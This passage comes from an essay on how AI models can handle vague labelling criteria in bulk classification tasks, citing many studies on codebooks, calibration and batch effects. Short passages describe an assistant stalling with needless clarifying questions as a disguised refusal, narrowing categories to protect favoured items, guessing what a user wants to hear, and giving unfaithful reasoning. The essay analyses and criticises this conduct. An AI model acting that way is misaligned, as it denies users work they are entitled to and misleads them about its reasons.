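2. Label each one under two or three readings that a reasonable user might have in mind.
3. Count the articles whose label changes. This gives an estimate of b.
4. If the count is near zero, skip the question and label the rest.
5. Otherwise, show the user two or three of the articles that changed and ask which of them they want.
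6. Label all 1,000 under the reading that fits the answers, and state that reading in the output.

Screening tools can do the extra labelling in under a minute. If 15 of the 50 labels change, b is probably between 19% and 44%. That range is wide, but it is precise enough for the model to decide, because with p at 0.4 even the low end means about 76 wrong labels in the full file.

Estimating b is easier than estimating p, because p depends on what the user has in mind and the sample contains no information about that. The model also has to generate the possible readings, and if it omits the political sense of "climate", no sample will reveal the omission. Even a sample in which no labels change doesn't prove that the criterion is safe. With 50 labels, b could still be as high as 6%, or 600 items in a file of 10,000.

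Answers about three articles can also fit more than one rule. A user who accepts the heat pump survey and rejects the fractions worksheet might want articles with findings about emissions or just dislike articles about schools. The model should say which rule it has inferred so the user can object.

Even with these weaknesses, the sample seems the best default when the file is large, the criterion is loose and the user is around to reply. It lets the model ask once it knows enough to ask a good question, but before it has done anything that needs undoing. If the first reading was right, the sample is more trouble than a flag. We should probably still prefer the flag for a list that somebody will only browse.

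When the user isn't available, the model can label every item twice, once for any direct connection to climate change and once for a substantial discussion of it. It puts the results in separate columns so the user can choose between them by sorting the spreadsheet. This fits the old Spec's preference for a robust answer, and Mowshowitz reads the new one as asking GPT to cover all its bases where it can. The method works best when the possible readings range from broad to narrow, and it gets unwieldy when the category has several unrelated meanings.

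### A single call that allows only yes or no

The earlier options are not possible in a single call, such as one where the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether one abstract "relates at all to climate change".

Under the 2025 rule for programs, the model should answer. OpenAI lets a model break a required format only when following it would violate a more important rule. In its example, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either word could give away private information, so the model declines in a full sentence instead. A vague criterion is far less serious, and the model is allowed to answer it with either "yes" or "no".

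If the model broke the format to object that the criterion is undefined, it would probably do so inconsistently across separate calls, objecting to some abstracts and labeling others depending on how borderline each one seemed. The developer would get a file with scattered gaps, or with objections that the program had recorded as "no". Breaking the format would be more useful if every call returned the objection, because the developer would then notice within minutes and fix the prompt.

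The model can still improve the labels somewhat by using the ordinary meaning of the criterion, under which the cement kiln counts and the psalter doesn't. This also makes the labels more consistent. The model processes each call separately, so the labels will agree only if it reaches the same reading each time, and the reading most people would choose is the easiest to reach. An ingenious argument for including the psalter might turn up in one call and not in the next.

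If the output format allows qualified answers, the model should use them for weak matches. For example, when a prompt asks for "yes" and a short reason, the model can answer "yes, but only a passing mention". The reason should describe the actual connection. If the model can't state a connection without exaggerating, that is good evidence that the answer is "no".

Whoever wrote the prompt can fix most of the problem. They can define the category, allow a third answer such as "unclear", and add a field for comments. In a batch of 1,000 items, they can run 50 and read the results before running the rest. They also have to decide who will look at the comments, and when. A program could, for example, pause the batch if more than a tenth of the answers are "unclear".

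In an example from OpenAI, a developer forbids ordinary text replies but gives the model a function called ask_clarifying_question. When a user asks for more efficient code, the model calls the function to ask whether they care about time or space. In a bulk job, the model could use this function to ask the same question a thousand times, so the program would need to show the user the first one and hold the rest.

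Like a developer, an agent that splits a job into single calls writes the prompt and chooses the format, so it can't excuse a bad list by saying that the format left no way to express uncertainty.

### Categories the model likes or dislikes

Two users might give a model the same file of grant descriptions, one asking it to mark every grant that relates at all to diversity programs and the other every grant that relates at all to gun ownership. Both plan to cut funding for the marked grants. If the model questions the first user before starting but complies with the second right away, its choice of when to ask for clarification is politically biased.

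An assistant that disapproves of a request can respond with too many questions and caveats. It can also read the category narrowly to protect items it favours, and present this as precision. When it likes the category, it may skip the clarifying question because the request seems so reasonable, and so give the worse list to the user it sympathises with.

The formula doesn't include the model's opinion of the category. But its inputs can differ between categories for good reasons, so even-handed treatment won't always mean identical replies. "DEI" has more competing definitions than "the Paris Agreement", which raises p. A list of people by religion can do more damage than a list of articles about religion, which raises c. A model can check itself by swapping in a category from the other side of the argument, with the same vagueness and consequences, and considering whether it would respond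 the same way.

OpenAI's revised Spec supports this approach, at least indirectly. Newsroom America reports that the Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. The judge suggested that ChatGPT might have marked grants because it guessed that Fox wanted reasons to call them DEI. If so, that would go against this default.

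A model doesn't have to help with every request. If it objects to one, for example because the list would be used to harass people, it should say so. Repeatedly asking for definitions of a term it already understands is a dishonest way to refuse, and it leaves the user trying to fix the wording when the wording isn't the reason for the refusal.

### Two sample replies

A historian uploads 800 article abstracts and asks for all those that relate at all to climate change, to have something to browse. Mistakes cost a few seconds each, and the historian can ignore them. The model should do the work and flag what the criterion let in:

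> I marked 236 of the 800 articles. I counted any article that mentions climate change or deals with something that directly affects it or is affected by it. Ninety of them only mention it in passing, so I've put those on a second sheet. I left out 14 articles on the ice ages, which are on a third sheet in case you want them.

The reply is specific enough to be worth reading, and it contains no questions because the historian can settle every open point by checking another sheet.

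An editor gives an agent access to an archive of 1,000 articles, with the instruction to delete everything that relates at all to climate change. The wording is the same, but deletion is hard to reverse, and other people may need the articles. The agent should try a sample and ask before it touches anything:

> I haven't deleted anything yet. I tested the criterion on 50 of the 1,000 articles. Ten are clearly about climate change. Whether another 15 count depends on how loose a connection you have in mind. Would you delete these three?
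>
> - a survey of why people bought heat pumps
> - a design for a cement kiln that burns less fuel
> - a maths lesson that uses climate change as one of its topics
>
> Once you've answered, I'll send you the full list to check. I also suggest moving the articles to a folder for 30 days before deleting them for good.

Suppose the editor replies, "Just get rid of anything related." This doesn't settle the kiln or the maths lesson, but asking again would be irritating. The agent can take the answer as a yes to all three, since the editor has now seen them and repeated the wide wording. It should say that it has read the reply this way, move the articles to the folder and send the list. If the editor had instead written "delete them permanently now, I don't need the list", that would be their choice, provided they have the authority to empty the archive.

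## Turning a vague category into an operational definition

After the editor rules on the heat pump survey, the cement kiln and the maths lesson, the agent still has to label the other 997 articles in the archive. It needs an operational definition, which is a written rule specific enough that different readers would label the same article the same way.

### What a definition has to settle

Social scientists have written such rules for decades, because they often sort thousands of news reports or speeches into categories. They call the document that holds the rules a codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses one for political events. Under its rules, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as "threaten", going through with it counts as "protest", and ending it after negotiations counts as "yield". Someone who had only the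 word "protest" to go on would probably put all three events in the same category.

The definition has to specify how much text each label covers. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses one dataset with a label for each sentence of a party manifesto and another with one label for a whole news article about a protest. The choice of unit can reverse the answer, since an annual report with a single page on emissions might get a "yes" for that page and a "no" as a whole.

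An operational definition also has to specify what counts as evidence. Mäntylä and colleagues compared models with human reviewers on six software engineering reviews and found that the models often relied on particular words. In a review of women's participation in open-source projects, the models rejected several papers on disengagement because the abstracts didn't use "contribution" or "participation". The human reviewers could tell what the papers were about and kept them. Across all six reviews, Mäntylä and colleagues traced ten wrong rejections and three wrong inclusions to information missing from the abstract. Expected words can also mislead a model, as when one accepted a case study of type 1 diabetes for the same review on women's participation because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

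The next step is to write rules for what the category includes and excludes. *EvoTaxo* (2026), which describes a method for sorting social media posts into topics, pairs every topic name with a short definition and lists of inclusion and exclusion cues. The most valuable exclusions are near misses, since clearly unrelated items don't need a rule. In the codebook that He and colleagues used, "aid" covers material help and "mobilize" covers military moves short of force, so peacekeepers could go under either. An added rule puts peacekeepers sent to help under "aid". Examples of items that do and don't qualify can guide the model on cases that no rule mentions.

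The last part of the definition covers missing information. Abstracts rarely give the year or journal of publication, so Huotala and colleagues advise against asking a model to judge either from an abstract. For facts that are only sometimes missing, the definition needs a default. A model won't necessarily keep a doubtful paper for full-text reading, as human reviewers do, unless the definition includes that rule.

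### "Relates to climate change", written out

Suppose a librarian is building a collection on climate change for students and has 1,000 abstracts to go through. A usable definition could look like this:

> An article is a "yes" if it has something to teach about the causes or effects of present-day climate change (the warming since about 1850), or about how people respond to it. The screener judges each article by the meaning of its title and abstract, ignoring the journal and the authors' other work. "Rising seas" is enough without the words "climate change", and the screener may add one well-known fact, such as that burning fuel gives off carbon dioxide, but not a chain of them. Relevant topics include sources of greenhouse gases and ways to cut them; effects on weather, nature, health or the economy; and adaptation, policy and public opinion. Examples of "yes" are alpine plants that flower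 earlier, a cement kiln that burns less fuel, and a survey in which heat pump buyers give their reasons, including emissions. An article is a "no" if it covers only earlier changes such as the ice ages, without using them to explain present warming; if it covers a single storm or hot summer with nothing about a trend; or if it mentions climate change only in passing, so that deleting the mention would leave its findings the same. Examples of "no" are a dam sensor that "may prove useful as climate change alters river flows", a fractions worksheet with climate change as a topic, and a list of who owned Welsh coal mines. The answer is "unclear" if the abstract is missing or cut off and the title doesn't settle the matter, or if the decision depends on a detail that only the full article would contain.

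The rule on passing mentions suits this librarian, who wants students to learn something from every article. If the librarian had asked for everything that relates "at all" to climate change, the model would need the librarian's agreement to exclude the dam sensor article.

The definition still leaves some cases unclear. For example, a study of flood scenes in disaster films might count as research on public opinion or only as research on films.

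### Getting there from a sample

Few users would write all that unprompted, but the model can build the definition from the sample described in the previous section, in which the user rules on items that change label between readings. For the librarian, it might draft three readings from the earlier list of climate criteria: "mainly about" (narrow), "discusses" (middle) and "one step" (wide). It might then show the librarian three of the disputed articles without revealing its own labels.

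| Article | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump survey | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dam sensor | no | no | yes | no |
| Cement kiln | no | no | yes | yes |

The librarian's answers fit none of the drafts. The middle reading comes close, but it would exclude every article on industrial efficiency that doesn't mention the climate. The model should check this distinction with the librarian: "You want work that helps to cut emissions even if it never mentions climate change, but you don't want passing mentions. Is that right?" If the librarian agrees, the model can write the full definition.

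The model then relabels the sample and shows the librarian which labels changed. It should also try the definition on a second sample, because it wrote the rules to fit the first one. When the librarian has no more corrections, the model saves the definition with a version number and labels the whole batch from the beginning. If the librarian changes a rule at article 600, the model needs to relabel the first 600 too. Otherwise the file will mix two definitions, and later readers won't know where the change happened.

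A random sample often misses rare items. If 1% of the articles belong, a random 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which classified papers on tests of AI agents, solved this by having a model label the papers first. It used those labels to pick 54 papers with at least two in every category, and two people labelled each one by hand. The paper refined its definitions three times before the final run, and kept adding to the model's inclusion and exclusion rules until the model agreed well enough with the human labels. The model still generally said "yes" more often than the people did. A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common a category is, so that estimate needs a random sample.

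The direction in which a model's scores differ from human scores can point to the faulty rule. In an example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a model scored the specificity of students' study goals in ten conversations. Its score was one point higher than the human score in seven conversations and matched it in the other three. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all seven would go the same way less than 2% of the time. In explaining one score, the model called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it had been giving credit for measurability and actionability, which it had not been asked to score.

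### Why people change their criteria after seeing results

The librarian may reject the dam sensor, then want it back after reading 30 more abstracts. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine experienced developers write criteria for judging how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The developers could rate the model's answers while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks.

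The developers added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two developers first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. All nine developers wanted a rule against hashtags, but one took this to mean leaving Nike out when the tweet said "#Nike", while another only wanted to drop the symbol.

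Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22, in which people need criteria to judge outputs but have to judge outputs to discover their criteria. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

This study was small and tested an old model, and its participants judged answers that a model had written, whereas the articles in a screening task already exist. But the librarian who has never thought about dam sensors is in much the same position as the developers. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) also describes 15 practitioners, using a different tool, who made their criteria more precise and added rules as they worked.

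Some of the change in people's criteria may be a reaction to the examples they happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this possibility after finding that some themes became less common in participants' criteria once they had reviewed actual outputs. A librarian who sees three articles about heating in a row might write a rule about heating. The developers who relaxed the proper noun rule may also have been adjusting to what the model could do, rather than working out what they wanted. The second sample gives some protection against overreacting to particular examples. To reduce the model's influence on the user's criteria, it can hide its labels until the user has answered.

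A definition can also go out of date. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's standards shifted between two rounds of rating research ideas, which could make a system tuned to the first round look better or worse than it was. A librarian who reuses the climate definition next year could first relabel ten of the old articles. If several labels have changed, the definition needs review.

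### Do models follow written definitions?

A written definition helps only if the model applies it instead of its prior understanding of the category. The two often differ, because codebooks tend to define categories more narrowly than their everyday names suggest (*Right Domain, Wrong Code*, 2026). *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) warned that a model given a full codebook might still use the general concept it learned in training.

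Mishra and colleagues tested this by moving each definition to a different category name. If the description of a rally appeared under "march", for example, a model that followed the definitions would label a rally "march". Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the moved definition for 10.75% of the news articles about protests and gave the original label for 55.8%. In a smaller test on 200 of the articles, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B also gave the original label more often (57%) than it followed the moved definition (24.5%).

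Swapping a category with its neighbour is a strange thing to ask of a model. Real users usually want to shift a category's edge, and Mishra and colleagues point out that they didn't test new boundaries. They also used only open-weight models, all well behind the best of late 2026. Even so, it seems sensible to avoid a category name that conflicts with the definition. If the librarian wants only articles on cutting emissions, the prompt should call the category "cutting emissions" rather than "climate".

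There is better news about definitions that agree with their names. Researchers usually score this kind of labelling with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low. The hypothetical model in the first section, with 98% recall and 11% precision, has an F1 of about 0.20. For tasks with many categories, researchers often average the F1 scores of each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

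He et al. had four small open models classify the same political events with increasing amounts of guidance. With category names alone, the average F1 over 15 categories was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the full guidance raised F1 only from 0.893 to 0.914. Definitions seem to help most where similar categories are easy to confuse, which is also where a loose criterion causes trouble.

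But the models weren't applying the rules very consistently. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, without changing any definitions, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy hardly moved (61.9% before, 62.5% after), so a user who checked only the score would have missed the changed labels. Anyone who finalizes a definition before a full run should therefore finalize the whole prompt, including the order of the rules.

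Labelled examples can help a model more than definitions do. On ten medical reviews, Liu and colleagues got a mean F1 of 0.458 with the written criteria alone. Adding random labelled examples raised it to 0.508, and choosing examples similar to the abstract in question raised it to 0.552. Mishra and colleagues also saw large gains from similar examples on two of their three datasets, although random ones made their results worse. On those two datasets, a simple program that ignored the definitions and copied the most common label among the same examples achieved between 74% and 93% of the improvement. The examples had raised accuracy largely by supplying answers to similar cases, rather than by helping the model understand the rule.

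Old examples can therefore undermine a new definition. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.370 under the moved definitions when the examples kept their old labels, and 0.739 when the labels matched the new definitions. If the librarian decides to include passing mentions after all, the model has to rewrite the rule and also move the dam sensor to the "yes" examples.

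*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. If the rules leave something out, even an expert who applies them perfectly will produce wrong labels, and a more accurate model will only reproduce those labels more reliably. In the librarian's case, no model could have worked out from the middle reading that the kiln belonged.

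### How much rewording helps in screening

Huotala and colleagues tested whether clearer criteria improve screening and found small gains. They chose seven software engineering reviews on which models had done badly and disagreed about the criteria. They spelled out abbreviations, because a model could take "CI" for "confidence interval" when the reviewers meant "continuous integration". They split up criteria with several conditions, removed those that can't be judged from an abstract, reworded negative criteria as positive ones, and looked up vague terms in the published reviews. Otherwise they kept the original wording. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, screened 448 papers with both the original and revised criteria.

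Mean F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.19, and mean recall rose from 0.12 to 0.17. The average model missed 89 of the 107 relevant papers, down from 95. Nearly half of that improvement came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose recall rose from 0.11 to 0.31. But the average Matthews correlation coefficient, which also counts correct rejections, fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11.

The effect on individual criteria was much larger, in both directions. Huotala and colleagues measured agreement between the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. One review, on early versions of products, had a criterion that began "Do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs". Rewriting it as a positively worded exclusion rule, with the abbreviation spelled out, raised agreement from 0.138 to 0.750. In the same review, agreement on another reworded criterion fell from 0.741 to 0.130.

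Compound criteria were a recurring problem. A review on prototyping used a single criterion to exclude articles that ignored questions of method, articles that weren't peer reviewed or in English, and duplicates. Agreement on it was 0.475. When "written in English" became its own criterion, the models agreed on it perfectly, which Huotala and colleagues take as clear evidence for splitting. But agreement on the method criterion was 0.416, no better than before. Even after the split, someone had to explain what "considering methodological perspectives" meant.

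Negative wording can also cause a model to misjudge a paper it has understood. Mäntylä and colleagues describe a model that often gave a correct explanation but then made the wrong decision when the exclusion criterion was "The task studied is not a software development task."

Split criteria need a rule for combining them. In a review on time pressure, a paper had to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models sometimes rejected papers for not meeting both. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend that the model judge each criterion separately and a program combine the answers. This ensures the answers are combined correctly, but it can make screening stricter. When Huotala and colleagues tried it on all 24 of their reviews, with a revised prompt, average recall fell from 0.41 to 0.38.

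Settling a definition with the user is still worth trying despite the modest result for rewording, because Huotala and colleagues tested something narrower. As outsiders working from published reviews, they could clarify the written criteria but couldn't ask the reviewers about anything left out, and they tried hard not to change the meaning. In one of the seven reviews, the human reviewers had included every paper in the dataset, while the models rejected about nine in ten under both the original and reworded criteria. Either the criteria lacked something important or the reviewers had relied on more than the abstracts. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting.

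A study that Huotala and colleagues summarise comes closer to the librarian's procedure. Experts labelled the 100 papers on which models disagreed most, and optimising the prompts then raised recall for every model, by 3.7% to 37.1%. None of the screening studies cited here measured how much the labels improved after the person who wrote a loose criterion settled the disputed items.

### When the user approves a definition without reading it

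The librarian, given a page of rules, may read only the first line and type "looks good." The model's guess is then treated as the librarian's decision, and anyone who later opens the file will see a detailed definition that a person appears to have chosen.

The developers in the 2024 study did better than that. Six of the nine started by asking the tool to suggest criteria, then deleted some and added one or two of their own. But they were specialists with a researcher watching and up to 40 minutes for the task, so we should expect less care from a user in a hurry. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The suggestions may have fit what they already had in mind, or may have shaped what they thought they wanted.

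The human edits to the criteria were probably worthwhile. Shankar and colleagues compared their tool, which used human-approved criteria, with an older one that chose its criteria without human input. On product descriptions, their tool caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while the older one caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On medical transcripts, the two tools caught the same share of bad outputs. The tools also selected their checks differently, so the human edits may not explain the whole gap on product descriptions.

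The best protection is to ask the librarian about specific items before showing any rules, because the librarian can't answer "Would you want the cement kiln?" without making a decision. The definition will then reflect a few real decisions even if the librarian never reads it. The model can also put the most important rules at the top and state their effects, as in "This leaves out 90 articles that mention climate change only in passing." The librarian can object to that more easily than to an exclusion rule halfway down a page.

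To catch remaining errors in the definition, the librarian can label ten articles without seeing the model's answers, and the model can then compare the two sets of labels. Random articles are a weak test, since a definition that mislabels one article in five would still match the librarian on all ten about 11% of the time. Borderline articles are more likely to expose a bad definition.

If the librarian skips all of this, the model can still do the work as long as mistakes are easy to undo. But it should put a note beside the definition in the file saying, "The assistant drafted this definition, and nobody has checked it against actual articles."

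## How borderline items are labelled and calibrated

The librarian's definition doesn't settle how to label a few articles, such as the study of flood scenes in disaster films, but the model has to label them anyway. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the flood study may get the same "yes" as a study of melting glaciers, and nobody reading the spreadsheet can tell that the flood study was nearly a "no".

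### From a probability to a label

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If we ignore everything except "yes" and "no", and call their scores z_yes and z_no, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(z_no − z_yes)).

The probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between its score and the score for "no". A lead of 0.2 gives "yes" a probability of 55%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. A tool that always picks the more likely token has a cut-off of 50%, so it prints "yes" in both cases.

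The cut-off can turn a slight leaning into the same label for every item. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for each of 300 borderline articles. The tool marks all 300. If a small change to the prompt lowers the probability to 48%, it marks none. A tool that sampled tokens according to their probabilities would mark about 165 articles at 55%, but the selection would vary between runs.

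A forced yes-or-no format also hides doubts that come from missing information. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) let models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked information the definition required. Under one definition of protest, Gemma 4 31B labelled 9.1% of 3,249 texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate. If it could only have answered "yes" or "no", the share of protests could have been anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on how it handled missing facts.

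### Reasons written after the answer

Fox prompted ChatGPT to give its answer before its explanation. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the explanation depended on the answer. The most likely continuation of "Yes." is a reason for saying yes, and for the flap books that reason was inclusivity.

Models seem to defend answers they have already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tended to stick with their own earlier answer when they could see it. The tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the same kind of answer to another model.

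Asking for the reasoning first helps only up to a point. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that switched arguments so that it could answer "No" to two opposite versions of a question. A leaning towards "No" seems to have shaped the reasoning, even though the reasoning came before the answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning generally made models' judgements worse on an easier test set. On a harder set, weaker models often did much worse without it, while a few of the best did equally well or slightly better.

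In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested what drives models' explanations for their verdicts. Models compared pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program. The researchers kept the texts the same but gave them correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. Both verdicts and explanations shifted towards the labels. The effect was considerably smaller when the model had to write down its evidence first, with quoted passages, and then score the summaries from those fixed notes.

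A screening prompt can follow this order and ask for the relevant passage, then its connection to the category, then the label. Someone checking the results can compare the passage with the item in a few seconds. A model may still quote a sentence about public access and label it DEI, but the checker can more easily see that the connection is weak.

Explanations still carry some information, even when they come after the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers generally helped others predict how the models would behave in related cases. About 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from two small models, misled every predictor.

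### Are models too lenient?

In relevance judging, the task of deciding whether a text answers a search query, small models label texts "relevant" more often than human assessors do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections. The table shows the share of all passages for which each model's yes/no label was more lenient or stricter than the human one.

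| Model | More lenient, 2019 | Stricter, 2019 | More lenient, 2020 | Stricter, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 4% | 45% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19% | 11% | 19% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 7% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 6% | 23% | 3% |

Part of the gap may come from base rates, since a collection with more irrelevant passages than relevant ones gives the models more chances to be too lenient. But when the models used a four-level scale, they rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade. They tended to give it one of the middle grades instead of the lowest.

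*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that splits relevance into several criteria. The method's grade differed from the human grade by at least two levels on 1,009 of 4,412 query-document pairs, and was too lenient in 92.2% of those cases. Many of the documents that people graded zero and the model graded two seem to have been on topic but lacked the details the query asked for. A "relates at all" criterion would admit these documents, so the models may have been applying a looser standard of relevance than the assessors.

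This evidence doesn't show that models over-mark in general. In the first section's software engineering reviews, which had explicit criteria, models missed about half of the relevant papers. Yu and colleagues found that shortening a passage lowered its grade even when the meaning stayed the same, so records with very short abstracts might be at a disadvantage.

### Does a yes/no question invite a "yes"?

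Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. If models did the same, they would answer yes too often to "Does this relate to DEI?" Braun (2025) tested for this tendency in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using five models and 3,394 English questions about legal texts. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Another wording was a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?"

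The yes/no wording made all five models less likely to accept the statement. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times under the neutral wording, but answered "yes" 1,249 times when that option became a yes/no question.

The five models seem inclined to reject the statement they are asked about, although Braun concludes that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. When the question was reversed to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 1,918 times, but it had chosen the corresponding option only 1,265 times under the neutral wording. The other four models also moved in this direction.

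The pattern didn't hold in German or Polish, and all five models are now old. Still, the yes/no form alone doesn't explain well why ChatGPT marked so many grants, and the words "at all" are a more likely cause.

### Order and neighbours

When a model labels many items in one prompt, the other items can affect each label. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to grade batches of passages for relevance to ten search topics. Each batch ended with passages that people had graded 2 out of 3, placed after either four irrelevant passages or four highly relevant ones. GPT-4 gave these final passages higher grades after the irrelevant ones for nine of the ten topics, but Llama 2 70B showed a slight tendency the other way in the longest batches.

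*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how often the batch changes a decision. Five open models labelled 2,000 items per task, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. The tasks were judging whether online comments were harmful, grading short school science answers, and rating reviews. One model graded a student's correct answer "correct" with a probability of 97% when the answer appeared alone. In two of three random batches, it graded the same answer "partial", with probabilities of 100% and 85%.

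Moving items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and science answers. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent, but 6% to 15% of their decisions still changed. On the reviews, where most cases were clear, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed. The effect is therefore worst when many items are borderline, which is also when a vague criterion would do the most harm.

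Accuracy barely registered any of this. If e_A and e_B are the error rates in two runs, and e_AB is the share of items wrong in both, then the share of yes/no decisions that change is

e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

If both runs have an error rate of 25%, between none and half of the decisions could change. Xie and Alanwar also show why a small influence on the model's scores can change many labels. If the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in scores, and half of the items lie above the cut-off, their model predicts that a share arccos(1 − D)/π of the decisions will change. This share is 4.5% when D is 1%, and 14.4% when D is 10%.

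Majority voting only partly corrects the effect of batching on labels. Xie and Alanwar labelled each batch in nine different orders and took the majority vote, but more than half of the label changes remained because the items still had the same neighbours. Using 15 different batches solved that problem, though the majority label still differed from the label the item received alone in 8% to 18% of cases. On the harm task, for example, Gemma 4 E4B marked 49% of the comments when given them one at a time and 31% in batches.

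### Batch size and rare categories

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) recommends batches. It reports that eight models labelled 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000, and six of them lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with batches of 100, while saving over 80% of the token costs. This finding and Xie and Alanwar's can both be true, because the tweet study measured accuracy and Xie and Alanwar counted individual changes. Batches may be fine for someone who wants a rough total, but someone who will cancel grants or delete articles should label ambiguous items one at a time. Xie and Alanwar note that storing the shared instructions between calls recovers most of the extra cost.

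Batching can also push the labels in one direction. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared screening 6,642 papers from five software engineering reviews one at a time and in batches of 20. Depending on the review, 6% to 27% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions changed, as did 1% to 14% of GPT-5 mini's.

In the four reviews where at most 17% of the papers were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama included by 4 to 11 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, the share fell by 25 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of the papers in each batch, though this is a guess because only one review was balanced. GPT-5 mini's share also fell clearly in the balanced review, but it didn't move in a consistent direction in the others.

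In one review, screening papers in batches moved 101 of them from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those moves were correct. The overall score still improved because it gave extra weight to recall. Telling the models what share of the papers was relevant barely helped. This changed a few of Llama's decisions when it screened papers one at a time, and none of the 6,642 decisions it made in batches.

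People can also widen a category when examples of it are scarce. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. Llama's extra inclusions look similar, but Hida and colleagues compared batches with single calls instead of making relevant papers rarer over time. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes a standard AI model for learning from sequences that instead favoured the category that had become common. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity usually makes human observers more reluctant to report a target, and the direction can depend on whether they get feedback. A user can't predict from the human research which way a model will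 drift, so it is better to run a sample both in batches and as single calls.

### What calibration means for a borderline item

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. This is easy to check for a criterion like "published after 2020", but for a borderline item we first have to define "correct".

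One way to label a borderline item is by the share of informed readers who would include it. If seven in ten librarians who understood the task would keep a heat pump survey, a calibrated model should give "yes" a probability of 70%. Readers can differ a lot on a vague category. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw men, weak positions set up only to be knocked down, in the same 151 items. They found 7, 12, 40 and 42. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

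Annotators can disagree like this without being careless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes three annotators deciding whether edits had changed what a sentence claims. One usually counted more precise naming as a change, and the other two almost never did. This annotator had agreed closely with the others on the main set of sentences. The written rules didn't cover the question, so a model had no correct label to match.

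The other answer is the share of reasonable definitions under which the item belongs. Mamaev and colleagues had three models label the same texts under five published definitions of protest, and the share of texts included ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%. Nurses picketing a hospital counted under the 2021 edition of one set of rules but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes labour strikes. About a dozen people outside a school counted when the minimum was three participants but not when it was 50.

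Mamaev and colleagues also reworded some definitions without changing the rules. For protest, switching definitions changed 40% to 47% of the labels, while rewording changed 6% to 12%. The models were therefore responding to the rules themselves, at least in large part. (The sample contained many difficult cases on purpose, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary news.)

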